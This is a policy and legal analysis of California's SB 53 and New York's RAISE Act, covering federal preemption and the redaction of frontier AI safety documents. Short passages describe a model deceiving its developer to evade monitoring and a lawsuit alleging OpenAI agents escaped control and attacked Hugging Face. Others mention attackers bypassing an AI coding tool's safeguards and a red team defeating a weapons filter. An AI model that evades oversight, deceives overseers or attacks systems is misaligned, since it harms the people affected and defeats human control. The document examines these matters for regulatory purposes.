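# National-security and federal-deference provisions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

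## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, send state officials confidential summaries of certain risks, and report serious incidents. Neither law gives state officials the power to test a model or to block its release as unsafe. Both states acted without a federal statute on the subject. Opponents argue that catastrophic AI risk is a matter of national security and that only the federal government should regulate it.

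### How the two laws came about

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It drew on a report by academics and other experts whom Newsom had asked to study how California should approach frontier AI. The signing announcement from Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), lists weighing transparency against considerations such as security risks among the group's recommendations. It also cites "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy" as a justification for the law. That justification leaves room for a later federal law, and the drafters wrote parts of the statute with one in mind.

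New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it the following year. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the main body of the act and replaced it with text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Many accounts of the RAISE Act still describe the superseded text, a considerably tougher law. The law firm Cooley describes the changes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original act required a yearly outside audit and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. It identified large developers by their spending on computing, protected whistleblowers, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation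 and $30 million for later ones. The state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services had oversight. The amended act contains none of these provisions.

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when its governor signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces much of the law to the California and New York acts, and Dougherty (2026) reports that it adds yearly independent audits.

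### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A foundation model is one that a developer has trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to read X-rays would fall outside the definition however much computing went into it.

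Developers must count the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes to an earlier foundation model. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it later. Cooley advises companies that substantially modify other firms' frontier models to check whether the law now covers them.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to with the intention of using that much computing. The definition applies from the start of training, so a company can have legal duties before it has a product. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a small laboratory inside a large conglomerate is a large frontier developer, while an independent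 start-up with an equally capable model may not be. The heavier duties and almost all the penalties fall on large frontier developers.

These thresholds will become outdated as computing gets cheaper. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Where a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

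The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

### Catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the two laws refers back to one term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

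- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The argument about national security arose because the list includes weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, subjects on which federal agencies hold most of the expertise and secrets. The same definition covers murder, theft and extortion, which are ordinary matters of state criminal law.

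The definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident, so a long run of small AI-driven frauds would not qualify, whatever the total. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

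### Critical safety incidents

While catastrophic risk concerns what might happen, a critical safety incident is an event that a developer has to report. Both laws list the same four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
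- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

Under both laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result. Deception by a model is the only incident reportable before any harm has occurred. California's separate whistleblower rules use a broader definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage and is not limited to frontier models.

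Under SB 53, loss of control of an AI model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet that July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An intrusion that killed or injured no one would be reportable only if it caused damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk or involved deception aimed at OpenAI's own controls. The suit's caption cites California's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definitions. SB 53 leaves such suits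 open because its duties add to those under other laws.

### The duties

The table lists each party's obligations. The receiving offices are the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services (the New York office).

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
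| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES; the New York office |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES; the New York office |
| No materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, with an added rule for large ones | Not a filing |
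| Disclosure statement and fee | Large frontier developers, New York only | The New York office |

The frontier AI framework is a published document in which the developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights and its handling of risks from models that it uses internally. Neither state prescribes what the developer must decide on these topics. A developer may set its thresholds high or low, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. This approach makes a voluntary industry practice binding without requiring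 the states to write their own technical standards for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its deployment. Smaller developers must include only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the long technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact certain material from both the framework and the transparency report, including on national-security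 grounds.

Deployment means making the model available to a third party, but access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A company could therefore use a very powerful model internally for months without having to publish a transparency report on it. Both laws partly fill that gap by requiring a large developer to send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In California the developer may set a different reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to the schedule.

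Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them in California and within 72 hours in New York, with a shorter deadline for imminent danger to life. Under either law, a developer may be able to meet this duty by following a federal reporting standard that the state has designated.

Frontier developers may not make false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

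Each state also has a requirement of its own. California forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on safety incidents and who disclose a serious danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. New York dropped its equivalent in the 2026 amendment but requires large developers to register. Before a large developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement of its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. EconoTimes, in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), reported in November that registration had opened and that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to complete it. The New York office also has broad power to make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without a new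 statute.

### Penalties

In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. New York's penalty for the same failures is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York also imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement.

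The penalties are small for the developers that could owe them. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must provide basic transparency reports and incident reports, but neither state's main penalty clause applies to them.

### Preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it takes three forms.

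*Express preemption* occurs when a federal statute explicitly prohibits states from regulating something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. SB 53 has a similar clause that overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Courts can find *field preemption* without an express preemption clause. They infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that states may not regulate it at all, even with rules that match the federal ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court relied on field preemption to strike down a state penalty for failing to carry federal immigration-registration papers.

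*Conflict preemption* applies when no one can obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that state law could not require generic drug makers to use a stronger warning, because federal rules required them to copy the brand-name label.

All three ordinarily require an existing federal law. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pass a law that would preempt state AI laws, and Cooley advised developers that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stay in force until Congress or the courts acted.

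The provisions that bear on the dispute over federal authority allow published documents to be redacted, create confidential channels for reports to the state, let developers meet incident-reporting requirements by complying with federal ones, and exclude lawful federal activity. California's law also does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it.

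## The objection that catastrophic AI risk is for the federal government alone

The exclusivity objection is that catastrophic AI risk is a matter of national security, so states should leave it alone even if Congress does nothing. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, made this case to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025, eleven days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, placed the regulation of frontier models "squarely and exclusively in the authority of the national government". He gave the example of biological weapons, arguing that AI has made them easier to create and use while defenses have lagged, and that the country may soon face synthetic pathogens that nobody detects in time. He considered preparing for that threat a national task that state laws, however well meant, must not delay.

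Testifying at the same hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to override state rules on frontier models and the companies that build them (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He argued that such rules harm the country more than they benefit any one state, and that state officials lack the knowledge to write them.

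*We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy*, a later commentary in The American Mind, published by the conservative think tank the Claremont Institute, compares AI to weapons technology. It cites a Chinese-run hacking campaign that bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's coding tool and used it against about 30 companies. It concedes that SB 53 is fairly tame but argues that the problem is "not with any particular law but with the principle itself", since the next state may pass something much harsher. The piece also implies that California approves developers' safety plans, but no state office does.

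By March 2026 the objection had become White House policy. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and the ability to enforce general laws against AI developers, including laws on fraud and harm to children. California's suit against OpenAI cites general statutes and may well be allowed, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act almost certainly would not be, because they single out frontier developers.

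The strongest version of the argument starts with what the most capable models could do. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen, or breaks into a power grid on its own, is more like weapons technology than a consumer product. Foreign governments have strong reasons to steal it. Much of the intelligence needed to judge the danger is classified, and the harm would cross state lines. On this view, a state should not decide how much risk the country runs from an AI model just because the developer is based there, any more than California should for a new missile built in Los Angeles.

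That argument combines four claims:

- *Constitutional:* defense and foreign affairs belong to Washington.
- *Capability:* states lack the intelligence, security clearances and expertise to regulate catastrophic risk.
- *Exposure:* the documents that states make developers publish, and the files that state offices keep, give adversaries useful information.
- *Uniformity:* one state's rules shape a model that people use everywhere.

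The terms of both laws open them to this objection. Their definitions of catastrophic risk list weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks first, and both laws let developers redact documents on national-security grounds. In allowing these redactions, both legislatures accepted that the documents they require may contain national-security information.

### The constitutional claim

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and raise armies. It forbids states to make treaties and, without Congress's consent, to keep troops in peacetime or go to war unless invaded. These provisions don't mention the safety practices of private companies, so Frazier relies mostly on the founders' reasons for replacing the Articles of Confederation, which had set up a looser union. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison complained that states' clashing rules on trade and currency weakened the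 whole country. New York charged passing ships a fee to enter and leave its waters. Frazier concludes from this history that the federal government should govern the development of frontier models and states should govern how people use them locally.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing in MeriTalk's *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward* that matters of interstate commerce are "reserved for regulation only at the federal level". That overstates the law, because states routinely regulate goods and businesses that cross their borders, within limits that courts have set.

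If the whole subject is off limits to states, redrafting these laws would not answer the objection. A clause that defers to federal law cannot give a state a power it never had. Removing weapons and cyberattacks from the definition of catastrophic risk would not satisfy Frazier either, because his rule would bar states from regulating the development of frontier models at all, whatever the danger.

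A narrower version of the objection is that states must not interfere with the federal government's own defense work, such as a military agency's use of a frontier model. This version is easier to answer, because a state can exempt federal activity and federal contracts. California's drafters took a step in this direction while the bill was pending. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists an exclusion for lawful federal activity among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

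The broad version is also hard to reconcile with existing state law. California's Penal Code, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, defines weapons of mass destruction and lists sarin and VX among the chemical agents it covers. If every subject with grave national-security implications were exclusively federal, those sections would be hard to defend. Frazier could reply that punishing someone who releases nerve gas is different from supervising the company whose model might help make it. That reply would depend heavily on his distinction between development and use, and the frontier laws don't fit neatly on either side. He would let states police deceptive practices and require disclosure in particular contexts. SB 53 works mainly through disclosure and a ban on false statements, but it applies them to developers, and some of its duties concern models that the public has never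 used.

### The capability claim

Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein made the capability claim in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), more than a year before the House hearing. They were writing about SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. A new state agency would have overseen the developers. Ball and Rozenshtein asked how a state with a $60 billion deficit and government pay scales could hire the necessary staff. They also asked how legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety against the harm to a strategically vital industry.

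The intelligence gap matters because a model's danger depends partly on who might use it. Suppose a model can guide someone through two difficult steps in making a pathogen. The danger is greater if a hostile group has already managed the other steps, and a federal agency may know whether one has when a state official does not.

To answer this claim, a state law would have to avoid leaving that kind of judgment to state officials. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely do this by letting developers set the danger thresholds. A state would also need a way to pass reports to people who can interpret them, and money to pay for staff. Both laws allow officials to forward reports to other government bodies, and New York charges large developers for its office's costs, which solves at least the budget problem.

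Careful drafting can reduce a state's need for expertise but cannot eliminate it. To prove that a developer misdescribed its biological-weapons risk, an attorney general has to show what the risk was. To challenge a national-security redaction, officials need some idea of the threat that supposedly justified it, and only the federal government can grant security clearances. Drafting choices that reduce the state's need for expertise also reduce what it can do with the information it collects, so critics can ask why it collects the information at all.

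The federal government also has a capability problem, though a smaller one than the states do. The White House recommends that Congress ensure national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, partly by consulting the companies that build them. Thierer would assign oversight to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for national-security risks. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) judged that the United States was still far from matching Britain's AI Security Institute, but they expected federal agencies to attract technical talent far more easily than states could.

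### The exposure claim

Frazier, Thierer, the American Mind and the White House do not state the exposure claim, though it follows naturally from their premises. A hostile intelligence service could learn from published frameworks and transparency reports which company's model is worth stealing and which defenses protect it. State offices create a second problem, because an office that receives regular summaries of internal-use risks from every large developer holds in one place information that a spy would otherwise have to gather company by company.

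How much the published documents add to the danger depends on what companies would have published anyway. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act describe publishing frontier AI frameworks as an established voluntary practice among the major developers. If that is right, the laws give adversaries only the information that companies must now publish and did not publish before. This reasoning does not apply to the confidential files, which no state would have without the laws.

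To answer the exposure claim, a state law would need to let developers remove sensitive material before publication, exempt confidential filings from public-records requests, restrict which officials can read them, and keep secrets out of the state's own annual reports. Both states have written versions of these rules. The California committee analysis shows that the drafters moved in this direction when they replaced a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally with a requirement to send the state confidential summaries.

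A statute can largely keep dangerous details from being published by letting developers redact them, provided the developers know which details are dangerous. It cannot protect the files a state holds as completely. Exempting them from public-records law keeps journalists from obtaining them but doesn't protect them from hackers, and a rule that officials must protect reports is only as effective as the state's computer security. Only not collecting the material would remove the risk entirely. Each redaction also leaves the public less able to judge whether a company manages its risks properly, which was the reason for requiring publication.

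### The uniformity claim

Frazier's version of the uniformity claim depends on how companies make frontier models. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Frazier says that case is different because a farmer can build separate pens for pigs whose meat will go to California and still sell the same product. *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, an essay based on his testimony, calls training two frontier models, one for the Bay Area and one for everyone else, "a billion dollar undertaking". He argues that companies would therefore train one model to satisfy the strictest state, and that model would be the one available in every other state too.

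Ball and Rozenshtein see a related but more fundamental problem. Californians may want a different balance between risk and progress from the rest of the country, but because most of the major AI companies are in California, its legislature can make that choice for Americans who cannot vote there. Thierer adds that states stop working as laboratories for policy when one or two large ones can impose their experiment on everyone.

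The objection includes two complaints, that companies face a patchwork of state rules and that California ends up governing the country. Reducing the patchwork by having other states copy California increases California's influence. *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, an eWeek article, reports that Governor Hochul presented the act as a remedy for the patchwork when she signed it, calling it part of a "unified benchmark". A second large state adopting California's rules would do little to reassure someone worried about California's influence.

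A state law would answer the patchwork complaint only if its definitions and deadlines matched those of other states or it let a federal standard replace them. To answer Frazier's point about training, it would have to avoid requiring changes to the model itself. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoid such requirements. Neither specifies how a developer must train a model or what the model must refuse to do, and a company can write one framework to satisfy both. Frazier testified before either law took its present form, and his argument about separate training runs is much weaker against a duty to publish documents.

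The objection still has some force, because one state's law can affect people in other states. A large developer must follow its own framework, so California can enforce a promise to run certain tests before release, and those tests can delay the release in Ohio. A state can draft its law to keep such effects small, but Ohio's voters still have no say in it. California and New York also still differ on reporting deadlines and outside audits, and only Congress can set a single national rule.

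Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that one state's influence becomes a reason for Congress to step in only when the state has adopted an unusual rule, the rule is a bad one, and it has a real chance of becoming the national standard. Vermont met all three conditions when it required labels on genetically modified food. Many experts thought the labels would confuse shoppers, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law overriding it. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that no state was about to set national AI policy in this way. Since then, frontier laws have spread, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers those of three states. This spread makes a de facto national standard more likely, but whether that standard would be a bad one is still disputed.

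### Federal primacy

Many people who want the federal government to lead on catastrophic AI risk do not think that states must stay out. David Beier, formerly Vice President Al Gore's chief domestic policy adviser, takes this position in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review. He would give the federal government "the predominant role" in national security, cybersecurity, the prevention of biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear materials. These areas cover much of what SB 53 defines as catastrophic risk. Yet he calls SB 53 a good start, prefers it to voluntary industry standards because it has legal force, and treats it as a temporary measure that a similar federal law could replace.

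Under exclusive federal authority, a state may not act even if Congress never does, whereas under federal primacy, states may protect their residents until a federal law exists, which then prevails. Congress can also choose how much states may do after it legislates. When it standardized nutrition labels on food, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. Gabriel Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, wants Congress to set minimum requirements on national security and existential risk that states could exceed.

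A provision that lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of a state one makes sense if the federal government has primacy over catastrophic AI risk, because the state gives up part of its role once the federal government is ready to take it over. Someone who believes federal authority is exclusive would see the provision as confirmation that the state knew it was regulating a federal matter.

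Most of this objection concerns what federal law should say, though some proponents also make constitutional arguments. Frazier says that the Constitution already reserves frontier models to the national government. Ball and Rozenshtein ask Congress to preempt state laws, which would be unnecessary if the Constitution already barred them. The White House also recommends legislation. Thierer thinks some state AI laws may already be unconstitutional because of the burden they place on interstate commerce, but he wants Congress to settle the matter without waiting for courts.

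### The case for state authority

States have always legislated to protect their residents' health and safety, under what lawyers call the police power. The RAISE Act's findings rest on this power, describing incident reports as a way to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Protecting people from mass poisoning or a power grid failure is part of this long-standing role, even when a foreign enemy might be the cause.

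Congress has not taken over regulation of catastrophic AI risk either. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, but the draft has no legal effect unless enacted. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress rarely removes states from an entire policy area and typically supplies a federal rule when it does override them. Even airline deregulation, which may be the main exception, was limited. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that the 1978 law left in place state laws on matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

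Nuclear power is probably the closest precedent for the exclusivity objection, since it combined catastrophic danger, secret knowledge and obvious military importance. Federal law barred states from regulating the construction and operation of nuclear plants, and from any regulation motivated by fear of radiation, but many other state laws affecting the plants survived. States lost this authority because Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act and later created a specialist regulator with inspectors at every commercial plant. The precedent supports federal control of the most dangerous technologies, but that control came with a federal safety regime that frontier AI does not yet have.

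Bullock argues that the country has divided authority over every important technology, including electricity and aircraft, in this gradual way, responding to problems as they appeared. Under his approach, Congress could pass a federal transparency law for frontier developers and preempt only the matching parts of SB 53.

Bullock concedes that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier development. He also describes the states' claim as strongest when a problem is purely local, which a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not be. Fu and Phillips-Robins concede that the federal case is strongest for model development and extreme security risks, which are the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

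Ball and Rozenshtein suggest that Congress's silence may be deliberate, and that Congress may have heard the arguments about catastrophe and given priority to research spending and existing law. A state that fills the gap would then be overriding a national decision. But Congress has also declined to block state regulation. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If inaction counts as a decision, that vote is at least as good evidence of a decision to let states regulate as the lack of federal regulation is of a decision against regulating.

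## Redacting safety documents before publication

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers remove sensitive material from the safety documents they publish. This is the states' main answer to the worry that those documents would help spies and attackers. The developer decides what to remove and doesn't need any official's approval.

### What a developer may remove

California's redaction clause is in section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code. New York's clause, in section 1421(5) of the General Business Law, is the same apart from trivial differences in wording.

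The clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law's transparency section: the frontier AI framework, the transparency report, and any revised framework with the reasons for the revision. It does not apply to internal-use summaries or critical safety incident reports, because developers send those to a state office without publishing them. A developer therefore has no express right to redact national-security material from these confidential filings, though it can keep the wording general.

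A redaction must be necessary for at least one of five purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

The first two grounds for redaction cover only the developer's own secrets and systems. If a safety document described a weakness in a customer's network, the developer would have to argue that publishing it would endanger public safety or national security to redact that description. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit are not grounds for redaction.

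The last purpose covers redactions that the developer has no choice but to make. If a federal agency shares classified intelligence with a company to help it design a test, federal law forbids the company to publish that intelligence, and the redaction clause ensures that state law does not require it to. An informal request from a federal official is not a law, so a company that removed something at an agency's suggestion would have to justify the redaction on national-security or public-safety grounds.

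Neither state defines "necessary". The clause does not make the developer's belief sufficient, and it has no good-faith defense, unlike the ban on false statements in the same section. A court could therefore decide for itself whether a redaction was necessary, and might consider whether a vaguer sentence would have protected the secret as well as deleting the paragraph. Judges usually defer to the federal executive on what would damage national security, but they have less reason to defer to a company with a commercial interest in the answer. A large developer that removes too much has arguably failed to publish a compliant document, which exposes it to a civil penalty.

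The clause permits redactions but does not require them, so a developer that published a dangerous detail would not violate the clause, though another law might apply.

A developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. A reader should learn roughly what kind of material is missing and why. This duty applies only as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. For example, a note that a company had removed the name of a particular toxin's supplier might reveal which toxin it had tested, so the company could use a more general description. The wording might excuse a developer from disclosing a redaction at all if doing so would reveal the secret.

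The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause does not specify when the five years start, or who may ask to see the information.

Much of the sensitive detail never needs redacting, because neither law requires developers to publish it. A large developer's transparency report need only contain summaries of its risk assessments and their results, so a company can leave out the name of a virus without having a redaction to describe or justify. New York's requirements for frameworks are stricter than California's. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that writes one framework for both states will probably have to meet New York's standard, and may have more to redact.

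### Who can see behind a redaction

SB 53 does not give state officials the unredacted version of a published document, so they read the same copy on the company's website as everyone else.

New York's original act was stricter, giving the Attorney General access, on request, to the safety protocol behind the published version. The amended act's transparency section contains no such right. The New York office may be able to restore some access through its rule-making power, but a company could argue that the legislature deliberately removed it.

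Officials can still get the redacted text by investigating. California's Attorney General has general powers to subpoena documents when looking into possible violations of state law, and can demand more in discovery after filing suit. SB 53 leaves these powers intact, and its retention rule means the original text should still exist when investigators ask for it. But a subpoena is slower than access on request. The company can contest it in court, and in practice an office with many other cases will want some reason for suspicion before it investigates, which the redaction may hide.

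Employees could supply evidence of improper redactions. SB 53 protects safety staff as whistleblowers when they report violations of the act or serious dangers. Some of them will have worked on the evaluations that the company summarizes, so they are well placed to notice when a redaction hides an embarrassing result instead of a dangerous one. New York's amended act has no such protections, so its Attorney General depends more on chance discoveries or on information that emerges in California.

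Illinois's S.B. 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

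An auditor with that access can compare a published summary with the full evaluation, which state officials cannot routinely do. According to Levi and colleagues, within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Illinois officials therefore learn whether the auditor found violations, but the most sensitive evidence stays with the company. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years, considerably longer than California or New York requires for redacted text.

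Latham & Watkins, another law firm, found no equivalent of the audit duty in California or New York law. New York's original act had one. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes its removal to months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Federal law may yet bring audits back. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress under which the federal government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large frontier developers.

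### An example: testing a model for help with biological weapons

Suppose a large developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with an undergraduate degree in biology to make a dangerous virus. It recruits 40 volunteers and asks each to plan ten stages of the work. Half use the model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only a web search. Specialists then mark the plans. The volunteers with the model get seven stages right on average, and the others get four.

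The company's framework sets the danger threshold at six stages, so the model has crossed it. The company adds a filter that blocks requests of this kind and hires an outside firm to attack it. The firm gets past the filter twice in 300 hours of work. The company fixes both weaknesses and prepares to release the model, so it must publish a transparency report.

| Part of the evaluation | What the company could withhold | What it would still have to disclose |
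|---|---|---|
| The virus | Its name and strain | That the company tested whether the model helps with biological weapons |
| The results | Which stages the model helped with, and the answers it gave | A summary of the result, including that the model crossed the threshold |
| The filter | How it works and how the two attacks succeeded | That the company added a safeguard and tested it, as its framework requires |
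| The outside firm | Its name | How far it was involved |
| A classified briefing on groups seeking the virus | All of it | At most a general note that federal law required a redaction |

If the company's draft report listed the stages at which the model helped most, the company could delete the list on public-safety grounds. It would then have to add a note such as "We have removed details of specific laboratory steps because they could help someone make a weapon." This note describes the character of the redaction and the reason for it while revealing very little that an attacker could use.

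The company might also want to hide the fact that the model had crossed the threshold. The clause does not list any facts that a developer must always publish, so in principle a company could redact even its main conclusion. But a company that considers a model safe enough to release would struggle to show that a one-sentence result is so dangerous that it must be redacted. The argument would be more plausible if the result revealed a weakness in the country's defenses against a particular disease.

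The ban on false and misleading statements still applies to the text that remains after redaction. The company could not delete the comparison between the two groups and then write that the model gave volunteers no significant help. It would also be risky to write that an outside firm had attacked the filter for 300 hours but omit the result, because most readers would assume that the filter had held.

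The law firm ZwillGen advises developers not to redact so much that their disclosures stop being useful, and warns that misleading statements may now bring civil liability. The ban on such statements does not cover bare omissions, so a company that writes very little about a risk is safer than one that writes a reassuring half-truth. The defense for reasonable statements made in good faith also applies. The Attorney General would also have to discover the misleading statement, which usually means seeing the text that the company removed.

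### How well redaction answers the exposure claim

The clause addresses most of the exposure claim for published documents. It allows redactions for national security and leaves the decision to the developer, which knows the most about its own models and defenses. Developers also have strong reasons to protect their model weights and research methods. Because they don't need a state official's permission to remove a sensitive passage, they don't have to send the official a copy that someone could steal.

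An announcement in December 2026 showed that companies will withhold dangerous findings without prompting from a state. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the National Institute of Standards and Technology's newer post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had also reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

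The statement does not mention state law, and the companies were not filing a transparency report. But if one of them later released such a model and had to summarize its assessment of cyberattack risk, the redaction clause would let it withhold the same methods on national-security grounds. It would still have to summarize the results, as the joint statement did in general terms. Neither state's law would prevent federal officials from advising the company on the wording. A national-security agency can therefore influence what a developer publishes under a state law without Congress preempting that law.

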